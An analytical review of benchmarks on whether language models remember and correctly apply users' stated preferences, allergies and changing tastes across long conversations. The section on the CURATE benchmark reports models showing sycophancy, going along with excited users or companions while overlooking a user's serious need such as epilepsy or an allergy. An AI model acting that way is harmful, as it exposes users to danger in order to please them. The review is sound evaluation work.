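PrefEval sorts errors into four types. When ten turns separated the preference from the question and the models got no reminder, they mostly made unaware errors, such as recommending the Thai restaurants without mentioning peanuts.

When Zhao and colleagues prompted the models to consider the user's preferences, unaware errors became much rarer, but inconsistent replies and invented preferences partly replaced them. Claude 3 Sonnet often replied that it lacked information about what the user liked and declined to recommend anything.

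Invented preferences and unhelpful replies both became more common as the conversations grew longer. When a model needs a preference it can't retrieve, it can either invent one or respond that the information is missing. The Claude models more often gave the second kind of response, which is the safer failure for a user with an allergy.

The change in errors suggests two problems. After a few turns, the models stop using the preference unless reminded of it. After a few hundred, some fail to retrieve it even with a reminder, and Claude 3 Sonnet's score in that condition fell from 99% at ten turns to 55% at 300. This second decline is hard to see in the zero-shot scores because they are already near the bottom when it begins.

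### Separating length from distance

Each turn PrefEval adds makes the conversation longer and moves the question further from the user's stated preference, so PrefEval can't separate the two effects. The content of the added turns could also have an effect, because the replies in them are generic answers that 25 different models gave to other people, and the model under test may imitate them.

RealPref's two histories of 142,000 tokens separate the effect of length from that of distance. In the one with most of its filler at the end, 105,000 tokens come after the last personal conversation. Guo and colleagues also tested shorter histories, starting at about 2,000 tokens per user with no filler.

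The models answered open questions, and a judge scored each reply from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, how well its suggestions fitted the preference, and general usefulness. In the table, "fell" means that all three scores dropped significantly.

| Change to the history | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 37,000 tokens | fell | fell | fell | fell | no clear fall |
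| 37,000 to 72,000 tokens | fell | fell | fell | no clear fall | no clear fall |
| 72,000 to 142,000 tokens | fell | fell | fell | no clear fall | no clear fall |
| Most of the filler moved to the end, same length | fell | fell | no clear fall | no clear fall | no clear fall |

The bottom row tests the effect of distance, and only the two GPT-5 models clearly got worse. The other three aren't necessarily robust, because a model counted as falling only if it got worse on all three scales, and a reply can ignore the user completely and still be useful in general. The weaker models also had less room to fall, so Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite seems stable here for much the same reason that Claude 3 Sonnet seems stable between 70 and 300 turns in PrefEval.

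The sign test used for significance counts only how many scores rose and how many fell, so it doesn't measure the size of the decline. Guo and colleagues describe the decline as clearest on awareness and fit, and steeper for the GPT-5 models than for the rest.

Guo and colleagues repeated the 37,000-token condition on 30% of the items. On true-or-false questions, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-5 mini got 81.5% right and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 67.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, previewed in April 2026, is the newest model in any of the tests described here. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, got 95% right on questions of the same kind when given only the relevant passages. Unless DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much worse than that at reading a short passage, the rest of the history lowered its score substantially.

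The GPT-5 result is good evidence that distance matters. The preferences in this experiment emerge over several conversations. For example, a user plans to try the gym, later reports giving up on it, and then joins a dance class and loves it. Putting most of the filler at the end brings these clues closer together, which should make them easier to combine, but the scores still went down.

Moving the filler also separates the question from everything the user has said about their life, as well as from the preference, so the model reads 105,000 tokens of impersonal requests just before it answers. The fall could therefore reflect what the latest turns were about, as well as how far back the preference was.

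### Does the kind of talk matter?

*Persistent Personas?* comes closest to testing this, although it studies roles assigned to the model rather than answers tailored to a user. Seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for just over 100 rounds. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash.

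Each character took part in two kinds of conversation. One was an interview with questions such as "What is your favorite food or cuisine?" The other was made up of requests that real users had sent to chatbots, such as requests for a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon. The experimenters stopped each conversation at ten different points and asked the same sets of test questions each time.

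The models drifted out of character in both kinds of conversation, and faster when they were handling ordinary requests. The two kinds also differed in length, but the difference in drift remained when the experimenters compared them at the same number of tokens. All the conversations fit within the models' context windows, so the models still had the instruction to play the character.

Some of the gap probably comes from how the experimenters measured it. They had a judge rate the replies within the conversations for style, knowledge and staying in character. A question about favourite foods gives Lestat far more chance to sound like a vampire than a request for shortbread does. The questions that followed each cut are a fairer comparison because they were the same in both conditions. On a personality questionnaire, the models moved away from their characters more after ordinary requests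 than after interviews. On questions about the character's life and expertise, the answers got worse by a similar amount after both.

As the models fell out of character, they went back to sounding like ordinary assistants. The experimenters identified words and phrases that distinguished the characters' replies from those of the same model with no role. By the end of the conversations, the replies contained 41% fewer of them. An unaware error in PrefEval is similar, because the model gives the advice it would have given anyone.

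Assigned roles are only partly comparable to user traits. A role applies to every reply, so a model that stays in character keeps adding examples of the role to the transcript. A user's peanut allergy, by contrast, gives the assistant no reason to mention peanuts while it answers questions about spreadsheets. An interview may therefore help a model stay in character more than ordinary requests harm it. A direct test for stated traits would compare personal but irrelevant talk with impersonal talk of the same length. For example, the user could describe their sister's wedding in one condition and ask for trivia in the other.

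### From 1,000 to 128,000 tokens with newer models

*Long Context, Less Focus* (Gu, 2026) tested several models from late 2025 on PAPerBench, a set of questions. The model reads a long description of a user and a vague request, such as one for a few GPRS modules (parts that connect a device to an older mobile network). The model then chooses which of five fuller versions of the request best matches what this user wants. The correct version might specify a table comparing the modules' power use and reliability, and exclude anything that isn't GPRS. Each wrong version has one flaw: it drops a requirement, ignores the user's background, adds an invented detail or is poorly structured.

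The table gives the percentage of correct choices. Guessing would give 20%, and the dashes mark lengths beyond a model's context window.

| Model | 1,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79 | 77 | 77 | 68 | 58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70 | 64 | 57 | 64 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66 | 65 | 59 | 57 | 49 |
| Devstral 2 (123B) | 52 | 50 | 34 | 36 | 37 |
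| Qwen3-235B | 48 | 40 | 37 | 38 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44 | 38 | 21 | – | – |
| Mistral Small (24B) | 35 | 38 | 18 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29 | 29 | 26 | 28 | 8 |

Accuracy declines at every step as the text gets longer in only three of the eight models (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Qwen2.5-14B), although Gu writes that it declines steadily in all of them. The other five improve at least once. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gains almost seven points between 32,000 and 64,000 tokens.

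The samples are too small to establish the shape of the curve. PAPerBench has 156 items at each of the longest settings, which gives a standard error of about 4 points. It has 2,000 items at each of the shorter settings, but every score at 16,000 and 32,000 tokens corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 151, so those scores probably come from similarly small samples. The difference between two scores then has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and Claude's gain could easily be chance. The overall falls of 17 to 21 points in the top three models are very unlikely to be chance, because they are more than three times their standard errors.

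Each of these three models lost a little over a third of its advantage over guessing, which would score 20%. That loss seems modest next to PrefEval's, but the two tests measure different things. In PAPerBench, the answer options contain cues that the user's background matters. PrefEval's scores also decline less on multiple-choice questions than on open ones. The best zero-shot multiple-choice score fell from 95% with about 200 tokens of conversation to 74% at 3,000 and 53% at 84,000.

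The text that Gu added is partly relevant. Qwen3-235B wrote it in rounds, each continuing the description of the same user, and Gu inserted private details such as phone numbers and addresses, along with decoys. A longer version therefore contains more about the user, some of which could reasonably affect the choice. PAPerBench measures how well models handle longer and longer descriptions of one user, which is a different problem from ignoring material unrelated to the user.

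The types of error cast more doubt on PAPerBench as a measure of forgetting. Between 1,000 and 128,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Flash's error rate about doubled, but options that dropped a requirement fell from 15% to 12% of all its answers (from 74% to 29% of its errors). Options with a poor structure rose from 3% to 20% of all answers and options with an invented detail from 2% to 9%, which accounts for the whole fall in accuracy.

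A typical badly structured option combines requests for a short answer and exhaustive technical detail, and a model could reject it without any information about the user. Rejecting an invented detail does depend on the description, because the model has to confirm that the detail isn't in it, which gets harder as the text grows. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-235B, the two models whose errors Gu breaks down, almost never chose the option that ignored the user's background at 128,000 tokens. Qwen3-235B also didn't drop requirements more often in longer texts. Both models made worse choices as the text grew, but there is little sign that they lost track of what the user wanted.

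Llama 3.3 70B's score of 8% at 128,000 tokens is well below what guessing would give, so it needs a separate explanation. That length is the limit of the model's context window, so many of its replies may have been cut short or may not have named an option.

### Using earlier information in conversation

The most encouraging figures for newer models come from MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversations. One of its four categories, inference memory, tests whether a model uses information the user gave earlier. Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, report that Gemini 3 Pro passed 82% of these tasks and that several other models passed more than 70%. Models have improved most in this category and in keeping to earlier instructions.

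The models wrote these replies themselves, so the high scores don't come from comparing options. In PrefEval, most of the strongest models of 2024 respected 7% of restaurant preferences after ten turns. The tasks and scoring differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap, and the newer models are very probably better at using what a user has told them.

MultiChallenge doesn't show how much the intervening turns weaken answers, because its tasks have no matching version without those turns. The 18% of tasks that Gemini 3 Pro failed could include some it would have failed anyway. The update used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, which may favour the style of the top scorer, Gemini 3 Pro, because they belong to the same family. Gupta and Siegel chose that judge because its rate of agreement with human ratings was over five percentage points higher than the previous judge's. They also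 rewrote about 54 ambiguous tasks, so scores from before and after the update aren't strictly comparable.

The progress is uneven across models. Over all four categories, Gemini 3 Pro scored 66%, GPT-5.1 63% and Claude Opus 4.5 59%, while the open models DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-235B scored 46% and 41%. Gupta and Siegel found that open models were furthest behind in inference memory and one other category. An open model that someone runs on their own computer, perhaps to keep their medical details private, is therefore likely to use those details less reliably than Gemini 3 Pro would.

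## What happens when the distractor is itself about someone's preferences?

If a user with a peanut allergy mentions that their partner loves pad thai, the model has a reason to recommend a Thai food festival, which trivia would not give it. Long conversations contain many competing distractors like this, including the wishes of partners, children and colleagues, and the user's own tastes in matters unrelated to the current question.

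### One serious need and up to three other people

Most of *CURATE* is about other people's wishes. Alberts and colleagues wrote 337 cases, each pairing a user's serious need with an activity that is harmless for most people. The cases are split about evenly among severe allergies, severe phobias, physical constraints such as blindness, and trauma that certain situations bring back. The experimenters balanced the groups because models did better on allergies than on other needs in early trials. Users with a phobia also say they have "no interest in overcoming it", which rules out recommending the activity as a way to overcome the phobia.

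In one case, the user has severe photosensitive epilepsy, so flashing lights can cause a seizure. The conversation has six user messages:

- The opening message mentions the epilepsy and adds three facts that don't matter here, for instance that the user has never married and gives to environmental charities.
- The next three messages are trivia questions, which a program picks at random from a pool of 707.
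- The fifth message describes people close to the user, such as a sibling who loves dancing, electronic music and being around others.
- The final message asks, with great excitement, whether they should all go to an underground rave.

Every case runs through five scenarios. One leaves out the fifth message, so the user would be going alone. Three add one, two or three people who would love the activity. The last also adds three people, but with randomly chosen tastes, such as reading, the beach and stargazing. It shows whether the trouble comes from wishes that favour the activity or just from having more people to keep track of.

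A reply passes if it mentions the user's need and takes proper account of it. The table shows the average pass rate of ten models, all from 2024 or earlier, and the scores of the best one.

| Other people in the conversation | Average of ten models | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 99.5% |
| One who wants to do the activity | 52.7% | 84.6% |
| Two | 46.6% | 84.9% |
| Three | 43.2% | 78.4% |

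A single conflicting wish lowered the average by 22.4 points, much more than random tastes did. Llama 3.1 405B scored 78.4% when all three people wanted to go. Its average of 88.4% over the five scenarios implies that it scored about 95% with three people whose tastes were random.

The models' scores differed widely. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.8% with no other people to 31.9% with three conflicting wishes, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 27.9% to 0.9%. The reasoning model o1-preview came second overall with 85.5%, but conflicting wishes lowered its score too. Llama 3.1 405B was both a tested model and the judge, so it could have favoured its own replies, but two human raters agreed with its judgments almost every time.

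A reply that doesn't pass can still be safe. In one case, a user with an overwhelming fear of the dark asked about joining an expedition into an unexplored cave. Gemini 1.5 Pro advised against it because uncharted caves are risky. The judge marked this reply as unclear, since it would have been the same for someone without that fear.

### The missing condition without trivia

All five scenarios include the three trivia questions, so *CURATE* can't show the effect of the trivia alone. On average, a quarter of replies failed even when the conversation mentioned nobody but the user. In some of those replies, the model may have lost track of the user's need during the trivia, and in others it might have ignored the need even if the user had asked about the rave straight away.

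Alberts and colleagues suggest that the trivia or the user's unrelated facts may have been enough to distract the weakest models. That's possible for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It's less convincing for the lowest scorer, a version of Llama 3 70B that wasn't trained to follow instructions and passed only 15.6% of the time. A model like that may give poor advice even without trivia.

An informal trial during the design of the test is suggestive but has the same gap. The experimenters told several models "my father died yesterday", and all of them replied with sympathy. After two questions about public holidays and family days in June, the experimenters asked what to do for Father's Day. Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini suggested presents or time together without mentioning the death, while Llama 3 70B did much better. The sympathetic replies show that the models understood the news. But the experimenters didn't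 try asking about Father's Day immediately after it, so the two questions in between may not have caused the omissions.

### Why did the other people's wishes matter so much?

Alberts and colleagues offer two explanations. One is sycophancy, the tendency of models to please people rather than give good advice, which they attribute to training that rewards likeable answers. The other is a bandwagon effect, in which a model goes along with what most people in the conversation want.

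The scores don't fit the bandwagon explanation well. Adding one other person lowered the average by 22.4 points, even though one person against one isn't a majority. The second person creates a majority but lowered the average by only another 6.1 points, and the third lowered it by 3.4. These later drops are smaller partly because weak models' scores were already too low to fall much further. But Llama 3.1 405B's score was still high enough to fall a long way, and it didn't fall at all when the second person was added.

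The experimenters also made each added person's wishes stronger than the last, so the strength of the wishes increased along with the number of people. The third person's wishes stress how meaningful the activity would be and end with "Something like this would mean a lot to them". A model that responded only to the strength of the wishes would produce the same decline as one that responded only to the number of people.

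To investigate sycophancy, the experimenters tested six models on several versions of the scenario with two other people. One version toned down the user's question from "Should we seize this rare opportunity to..." to "Should we do...". The average pass rate rose from 47.8% to 55.3%, so models were somewhat more likely to go along with an excited user, which is consistent with sycophancy. But the question is worded just as excitedly when the user is going alone, so the wording can't explain why the pass rate drops when other people are added.

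Swapping the roles is a better test, for example by giving the partner the peanut allergy and making the user the one who loves pad thai. The allergy is then no longer the user's, but it still matters for a shared meal. A model that favours the user's wishes should do worse, because the user now wants the dangerous activity.

| Model | User has the need | Other person has the need |
|---|---|---|
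| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.9% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 72.5% | 72.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.3% | 42.4% |

Llama 3.1 405B behaved as a sycophantic model would, GPT-3.5 Turbo did the opposite, and Llama 3 70B didn't change. GPT-3.5 Turbo protected the other person more often than it had protected a user who was going alone (27.9%). Sycophancy may explain some of the best model's mistakes, but it can't explain the models' mistakes in general.

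A simpler explanation, that models give too much weight to whatever they read last, may be partly right. The other people's wishes come immediately before the question, while the user's need comes at the very start. But more recent material doesn't always have more influence. When the experimenters moved the need closer to the question, to the middle of the conversation, scores fell, by almost 11 points for both Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 70B. Zhao and colleagues found the same weakness in much longer conversations. When they varied the position of a preference within 100 turns, the Claude 3 models followed it least often when it was near the middle.

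The format of the test probably also contributed. The instructions required brief replies, with no questions and with the answer before the explanation. A model without hidden reasoning therefore had to answer "yes" or "no" before writing anything about the user's needs. Mixtral 8x7B told a user with an intense fear of loud noises to go to a monster truck rally, then added that anyone sensitive to noise might want to reconsider. Brevity also matters because a reply about a shared outing has more to cover, and a short "yes, your sister will love it" already sounds personal. Random tastes don't add this pressure because they have little to do with the outing.

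It also isn't clear that the models weighed the wishes against the danger and chose the wishes. A model that did so openly would mention the epilepsy and recommend the rave anyway. The judge classed such replies as unclear, and they made up about 23% of that group. Most of the others in the group gave generic safety advice without mentioning the need. The short answers may hide some weighing, but in many failures the wish seems to have kept the model from considering the need at all. A reminder to consider the user's risks and constraints raised the average to 94.6%, so the models could still use the information.

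An experimenter could separate some of these explanations by giving the partner the opposite opinion of the same activity. If models also fail to account for the user's allergy when the partner can't stand Thai food, then a related topic is enough to cause the problem. If pass rates don't drop, the models are responding to someone's desire to go.

### Later tests of conflicting wishes

The models tested in *CURATE* are now outdated, but a later paper suggests that newer models still have the problem. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a single agent several users at once, each with their own role, preferences and level of authority. It tests 26 models and finds that leading ones often fail to keep their priorities stable when the users' aims conflict. But those users speak to the agent themselves and some have the authority to give it orders, whereas the partner who loves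 pad thai is only mentioned in the conversation and has no authority over how the agent treats an allergy. The result therefore gives no estimate of how a current model would score on the pad thai distractor.

*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) offers evidence on whether models lose a fact or misuse it. It tests agents that store facts about a user and look them up later, including cases where a stored memory conflicts with other evidence. In three memory systems, 61% to 62% of all errors came after the system had retrieved the memory it needed. Systems differed widely on the conflict cases, where A-Mem made 74% of its errors after finding the right memory, while LightMem made 96% of its errors because it hadn't found it.

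### Do the user's own other preferences get in the way?

Over months of use, a person tells an assistant about their diet, work habits and taste in hotels. Most of this is irrelevant to any one question. If other people's preferences distract a model, the user's own unrelated preferences might distract it too.

Zhao and colleagues found the reverse. They put a preference at the start of a conversation, spread others on different topics evenly through the unrelated chat that followed, and then asked a question about the original one. The chat ran for 50 or 80 turns, depending on the model's context window. Claude 3 Sonnet, which was reminded to take the user's preferences into account, followed the original preference more often as the number of others grew. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B showed the same general trend.

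In another experiment, the researchers added a preference that contradicted the one they were testing. For example, an invented user might say they like detailed summaries of papers and later say they like concise ones. The tested preference always came later, so it was the natural reading of what the user now wanted. The conversations had 100 turns and covered five topics. Adding an unrelated preference improved the results, and adding a contradictory one improved them more for Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 7B. Mixtral 8x7B did about equally well with either.

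The proposed explanation is that each extra preference draws the model's attention to the user's preferences in general. A contradictory one also draws attention to the right subject. For example, a user who states opposite preferences about the length of summaries has still shown that length matters to them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured only how often the models followed the preference, so they don't test it directly.

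### When irrelevant preferences do harm

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*, reached the opposite result with a test called PERG. It uses 7,208 multiple-choice questions with known right answers, on subjects such as medicine, physics, common sense and popular misconceptions. The preferences concern how the model should explain its answer, for example concisely, with practical examples or with cultural context. They should not change which option is right, so the test can check both whether the answer is still correct and whether the explanation suits the user.

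The measures cover only the N questions that the model answers correctly when it has no preference to follow. The experimenters then add the preference and ask these questions again. Of the new answers, C are still correct, F follow the preference, and B do both.

- Breakage rate = 1 − C/N
- Alignment failure = 1 − F/N
- Robustness error = 1 − B/N

A reply counts towards the robustness error if it is wrong, ignores the preference, or both. With one relevant preference, Llama 3 70B had a breakage rate of 5.6%, an alignment failure of 4.4% and a robustness error of 9.0%. About 1% of its replies therefore failed in both ways (5.6 + 4.4 − 9.0).

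A further measure, performance variation, also counts questions that the model gets right only after the preference is there. If A is the set of questions it answers correctly without the preference and A′ the set it answers correctly with it, then

performance variation = 1 − |A ∩ A′| / |A ∪ A′|.

It is zero if the model gets exactly the same questions right both times, and it rises even when losses and gains cancel out.

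One of the broken answers shows how a harmless preference can lead a model to a wrong answer. When asked whether evil spirits can possess people, a model correctly chose "No, spiritual possession isn't real". But for a user who likes context and background, it described various cultures' beliefs about possession, came to treat the question as open, and chose "Yes, people can be possessed by evil spirits".

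To test the effect of irrelevant preferences, Okite and colleagues took five from PrefEval, including a liking for vegan skincare and a dislike of team-building retreats. They put the relevant preference third in a list with these five. The table shows each of the five models' results as a percentage of the questions it had answered correctly without any preferences.

| Model | Preference ignored, alone | Preference ignored, in the list | Wrong answer, alone | Wrong answer, in the list |
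|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 4.4 | 15.9 | 5.6 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.6 | 13.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 12.4 | 34.1 | 26.3 | 21.1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.9 | 35.2 | 17.3 | 17.8 |
| Janus 7B | 19.5 | 78.2 | 21.9 | 43.9 |

All five models ignored the relevant preference more often when it was in the long list of preferences. For Llama 3 70B, the rate more than tripled. The number of wrong answers changed much less, except in Janus, where it doubled. Janus coped worst by far, even though it is a version of Mistral 7B with extra training on a wide range of user preferences. Evidently, training a model to follow preferences doesn't teach it to pick out the relevant one.

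Llama 3 70B lost 5.5% of its right answers even when the list contained only the five irrelevant preferences, almost exactly what it lost with a single relevant preference. Some of this loss may have little to do with preferences, since almost any change to a prompt changes a few of a model's answers.

### Why the two results disagree

The choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement, because both experiments tested the same release of Mixtral 8x7B, though Okite and colleagues ran a compressed copy. Extra preferences helped the model in one test and nearly tripled its failures in the other.

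How well a model follows the preference before others are added probably matters most. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the preference is buried under dozens of turns of unrelated chat, and models often overlook it even with a reminder, so anything that draws attention to the user's preferences can help. In PERG, the preference appears in the model's instructions just before the question, along with an order to tailor the answer to it. Mixtral already followed it 87% of the time when it was the only preference given, so extra preferences could help little and could easily get in the way.

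The preferences also relate to the questions differently. A question about hotels in Rome naturally brings up what the user has said about hotels, and a liking for vegan skincare doesn't compete with that. A request for cultural context could apply to almost any question, but nothing in a physics problem suggests it. If that request is one of six items in a list and the other five clearly have nothing to do with physics, a model may ignore the whole list.

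Two of the five irrelevant preferences contradict each other, since one is for scheduled classes over learning at one's own pace and the other is for the reverse. The list may not be entirely irrelevant either, because someone who likes interactive classes might want a different kind of explanation. Each model was given the same five preferences in every question, so the results could partly reflect the peculiarities of this list.

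Spreading PERG's six preferences far apart in a long conversation would show whether their position or their content is responsible. Until someone tries this, the safest reading is that extra preferences can help a model remember that the user has preferences, but can also make it harder to pick out the right one. Assistants that save facts about their users and paste them into every prompt create a situation much closer to PERG, so PrefEval's encouraging result may not apply to them.

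### Whose trait is it?

In all these tests, the text makes it clear who wants what, but requests to a smart speaker in a kitchen don't come labeled with who made them. If a grandmother asks about her medication and her grandson asks about a game, the model receives both requests as if they came from one person, unless the software can tell their voices apart.

Al-Ratrout, Ravva and colleagues (2026), in *AFA*, call the resulting mistakes "persona confusion". They took 15 pairs of invented users and alternated their questions on one device, with ten turns per user and 300 in all. GPT-4o wrote the replies. In one condition, it saw a single shared history and was not told who was speaking. In the others, the software identified the speaker and gave the model that person's profile and separate history.

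When the users weren't identified, a rock fan who asked about clothes got a suggestion of "pastel hair colors and floral-inspired makeup". The details came from the other user, who had talked about dyeing their hair for Easter. Nothing in the text showed that two people were speaking, so it was reasonable for the model to respond as if one person liked both rock and pastel hair.

The experimenters measured how often a reply leaned towards the right person. They turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a program could calculate how similar two texts are. For a reply y, a user's profile p and a reference answer r, they defined

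lift(y, p) = sim(y, p) − sim(r, p).

A reply counts as correctly attributed if its lift is greater for the speaker's profile than for the other user's. Subtracting the reference answer is meant to correct for topic, since any reply about cooking will resemble a keen cook's profile. With the shared history, 35.7% of replies were correctly attributed, compared with 60.3% with the speaker's profile. Updating the profile after each turn raised the figure only to 61.3%.

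The measure can't show that the assistant was actively drifting towards the wrong person, although Al-Ratrout and colleagues conclude this because 35.7% is below the 50% expected by chance. A model wrote each of the dataset's reference answers for the right user, so they already resemble that user's profile. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reference answer has a similarity of 0.50 to the rock fan's profile and 0.30 to the other user's. A generic reply might score 0.40 and 0.30. Its lift over the reference is then −0.10 for the rock fan and 0 for the other user, so the measure counts it as confusion although nothing has leaked. Even a reply identical to the reference would fail, because both lifts would be zero.

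Many of the supposedly confused replies were probably just generic. Two people rated 25 replies from the shared history from 1 (could be for anyone) to 5 (deeply personal). The replies averaged 2.3, compared with 3.7 for replies written with an updated profile. The pastel hair example shows that real leaks happen, but the 35.7% figure doesn't measure how often they do.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because identifying the speaker also gives the system a ready-made profile. In another trial, the system started without profiles and had to build them from the conversation. It reached 41% after 20 turns, not far above the 35.7% for the shared history. Most of the 25-point gain therefore seems to come from having a good description of the user rather than from keeping the two users apart. A fairer test would give the model both profiles and vary only whether it knows who is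 speaking.

Systems that store memories can filter them by speaker. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026) found that restricting a search to the person in question reduced but didn't eliminate the risk of bringing up somebody else's information, without making the system miss more of the relevant facts. Filtering by speaker can't help when one user talks about several people.

*HabitusMem* (2026) includes a small test in which a user who has mentioned a new love of jasmine tea buys some as a birthday present for their sister, and the system has to write a memory note. Two models wrote notes for ten such cases on different topics, and all the notes correctly recorded a gift for the sister. An automatic check still rejected notes that also described the item as the user's own interest, even though the user had said earlier that it was.

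## When should later talk change the answer, and when should it be ignored?

An assistant that ignored everything after the user first mentioned a trait would get a perfect score on a test of distractors, but it would also keep recommending espresso bars to a user who later said they had given up caffeine. Most of the tests described so far hold the user's traits fixed, so they can detect when an assistant forgets a trait but not when it keeps relying on one that has changed.

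### Updates, exceptions and noise

Imagine a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee and later makes one of these remarks:

- "My doctor has taken me off caffeine." This is an *update*. The trait has changed, and every later answer should reflect that.
- "I only have enough credit left for the self-serve urn." This is an *exception*. The user still prefers hand-poured coffee, but this order has to do without it.
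- "My boss says pour-over is a waste of money." This is *noise*. The user has reported some social pressure, and their own preference stands.

In the notation introduced earlier, an update changes the trait t, an exception adds facts to the question q, and noise adds a distractor to d. The same remark can fit different categories depending on the question. "I can't face coffee today" is an exception if the user is ordering now, but noise if they ask for a good café next week.

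People's preferences change often enough to matter. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants named a new plan for the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect on a seven-point scale. For 17.5% of the plans that went ahead, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points at the next survey. Counting moves of at least one point raises the figure to 69.6%. The events themselves probably caused less change than these figures suggest, because ratings also shift when nothing happens. The estimates leave out cancelled plans, which would have shown how much. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, so they may not be typical.

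*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) gives another estimate, based on records of what real users click on and return to. It classes 13% of their 1,554 sustained interests as fading and 1% as short-lived bursts. Passing whims probably make up a larger share of all interests, because the analysis covers only sustained ones.

### Life events that change a preference

HorizonBench tests whether models detect preference changes that follow from events in a user's life. A program sets how an invented user's preferences change over six months, and then a language model writes conversations to match. When a life event changes a preference, the user mentions the event but doesn't state the new preference, though later conversations may show it.

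Mei Ling Chen, an invented user, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. In September, after a breakup, she tells the assistant that she likes its stories and imagery. Over the autumn her restaurant has a fire, the community rebuilds it, and she receives a national heritage award. By December, according to the program's records, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt", and the model under test must choose the most suitable of five replies. One is a three-step plan, another is a story, which is the outdated option, and the other three use styles she has never preferred.

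The test has 4,245 such questions about 360 users, whose histories average about 4,300 turns and 163,000 tokens. In 59% of the questions, the user's preference has changed. The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. The models averaged 26.3%, and ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

The scores are this low partly because of how Li and colleagues selected the questions. They kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the full history, which removed more than 90% of the candidates. Models tend to avoid the right reply to the remaining questions when they lack information about the user, so a model that doesn't use the history will score below 20%. When only three of the five models had to fail, average accuracy was 11.9 points higher. The scores are useful for comparing models on hard questions, but they don't estimate how often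 an assistant misjudges a real user.

Li and colleagues looked for failures to update by checking which wrong option the models chose. If errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options, 25% would fall on the outdated one, but the average was 29.2%. All 25 models were above 25%, 23 of them significantly.

The excess is real but small, at roughly three extra outdated answers per 100 questions about changed preferences. It varies widely with which of three models wrote the history. The outdated share was 38.2% in histories written by OpenAI's o3, 25.7% in those by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% in those by Gemini 3 Flash. Nearly all of the excess comes from the o3 histories, which supply less than a quarter of the questions. Perhaps o3 wrote outdated replies that looked unusually good. The rate at which models choose the outdated option without any history would be a better baseline than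 25%.

Comparing changed and unchanged preferences gives more consistent evidence. In HorizonBench, all 25 models were less accurate when the preference had changed, by 2.7 points on average, and the gap was similar for all three writers. But the models chose correctly only 27.9% of the time even when the preference hadn't changed, so most of their errors aren't failures to update.

To test whether people could infer a liking for step-by-step plans from events such as a fire and an award, Li and colleagues showed three people the user's old preference and what the user had said about the life event for each of 60 questions. A majority picked the intended new preference on 86.7% of the questions. Their task was easier than the models' because they knew which preference to think about and chose between named preferences instead of full replies. But the models averaged only 29.9% on the 42 questions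 that all three people got right, so unclear events can't explain most of the models' errors.

### Is the irrelevant text to blame?

A history of 163,000 tokens contains much that is irrelevant to the question. To test whether this was the problem, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and kept only the conversations that showed the old preference, mentioned the life event or showed the new preference. They tested two of the newest models.

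| What the model read | Median tokens | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 117,000 | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 5,300 | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 5,300 | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing about 95% of the text made neither model more accurate, so irrelevant material can't be the main reason for their errors on these questions, although a sample of 200 could miss a small effect. Stating the change in preference in one sentence raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. The models could use the new preference when it was stated, but often failed to infer it from the conversations.

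The result is clearer for GPT-6 Astra than for Gemini. As a control, Li and colleagues replaced the sentence stating the change with an irrelevant one, in which the user mentions clearing out their email inbox. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy barely changed, but Gemini's rose by 4.6 points, almost half of its gain on the same questions with the original sentence. Some of Gemini's 11-point gain may therefore be due to chance or to adding any sentence at that point.

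This experiment also doesn't show that unrelated talk is harmless in ordinary use. Each question asks which reply "best aligns with the user's preferences", which works as a reminder. A reminder undid most of the early damage in PrefEval, so HorizonBench can't show how much harm unrelated talk does without one. It does show that a model told to consult the user's preferences can still get the current one wrong.

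### Searching the history for a change

Many assistants search a user's history for passages that resemble the question instead of reading all of it. Searching should help little if the difficulty lies in inferring that a preference has changed. In HorizonBench, Li and colleagues gave five models ten turns from the history, chosen by keyword, similarity of meaning or recency. Every method lowered every model's accuracy on changed preferences. Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 52.1% with the full history to between 40% and 43%.

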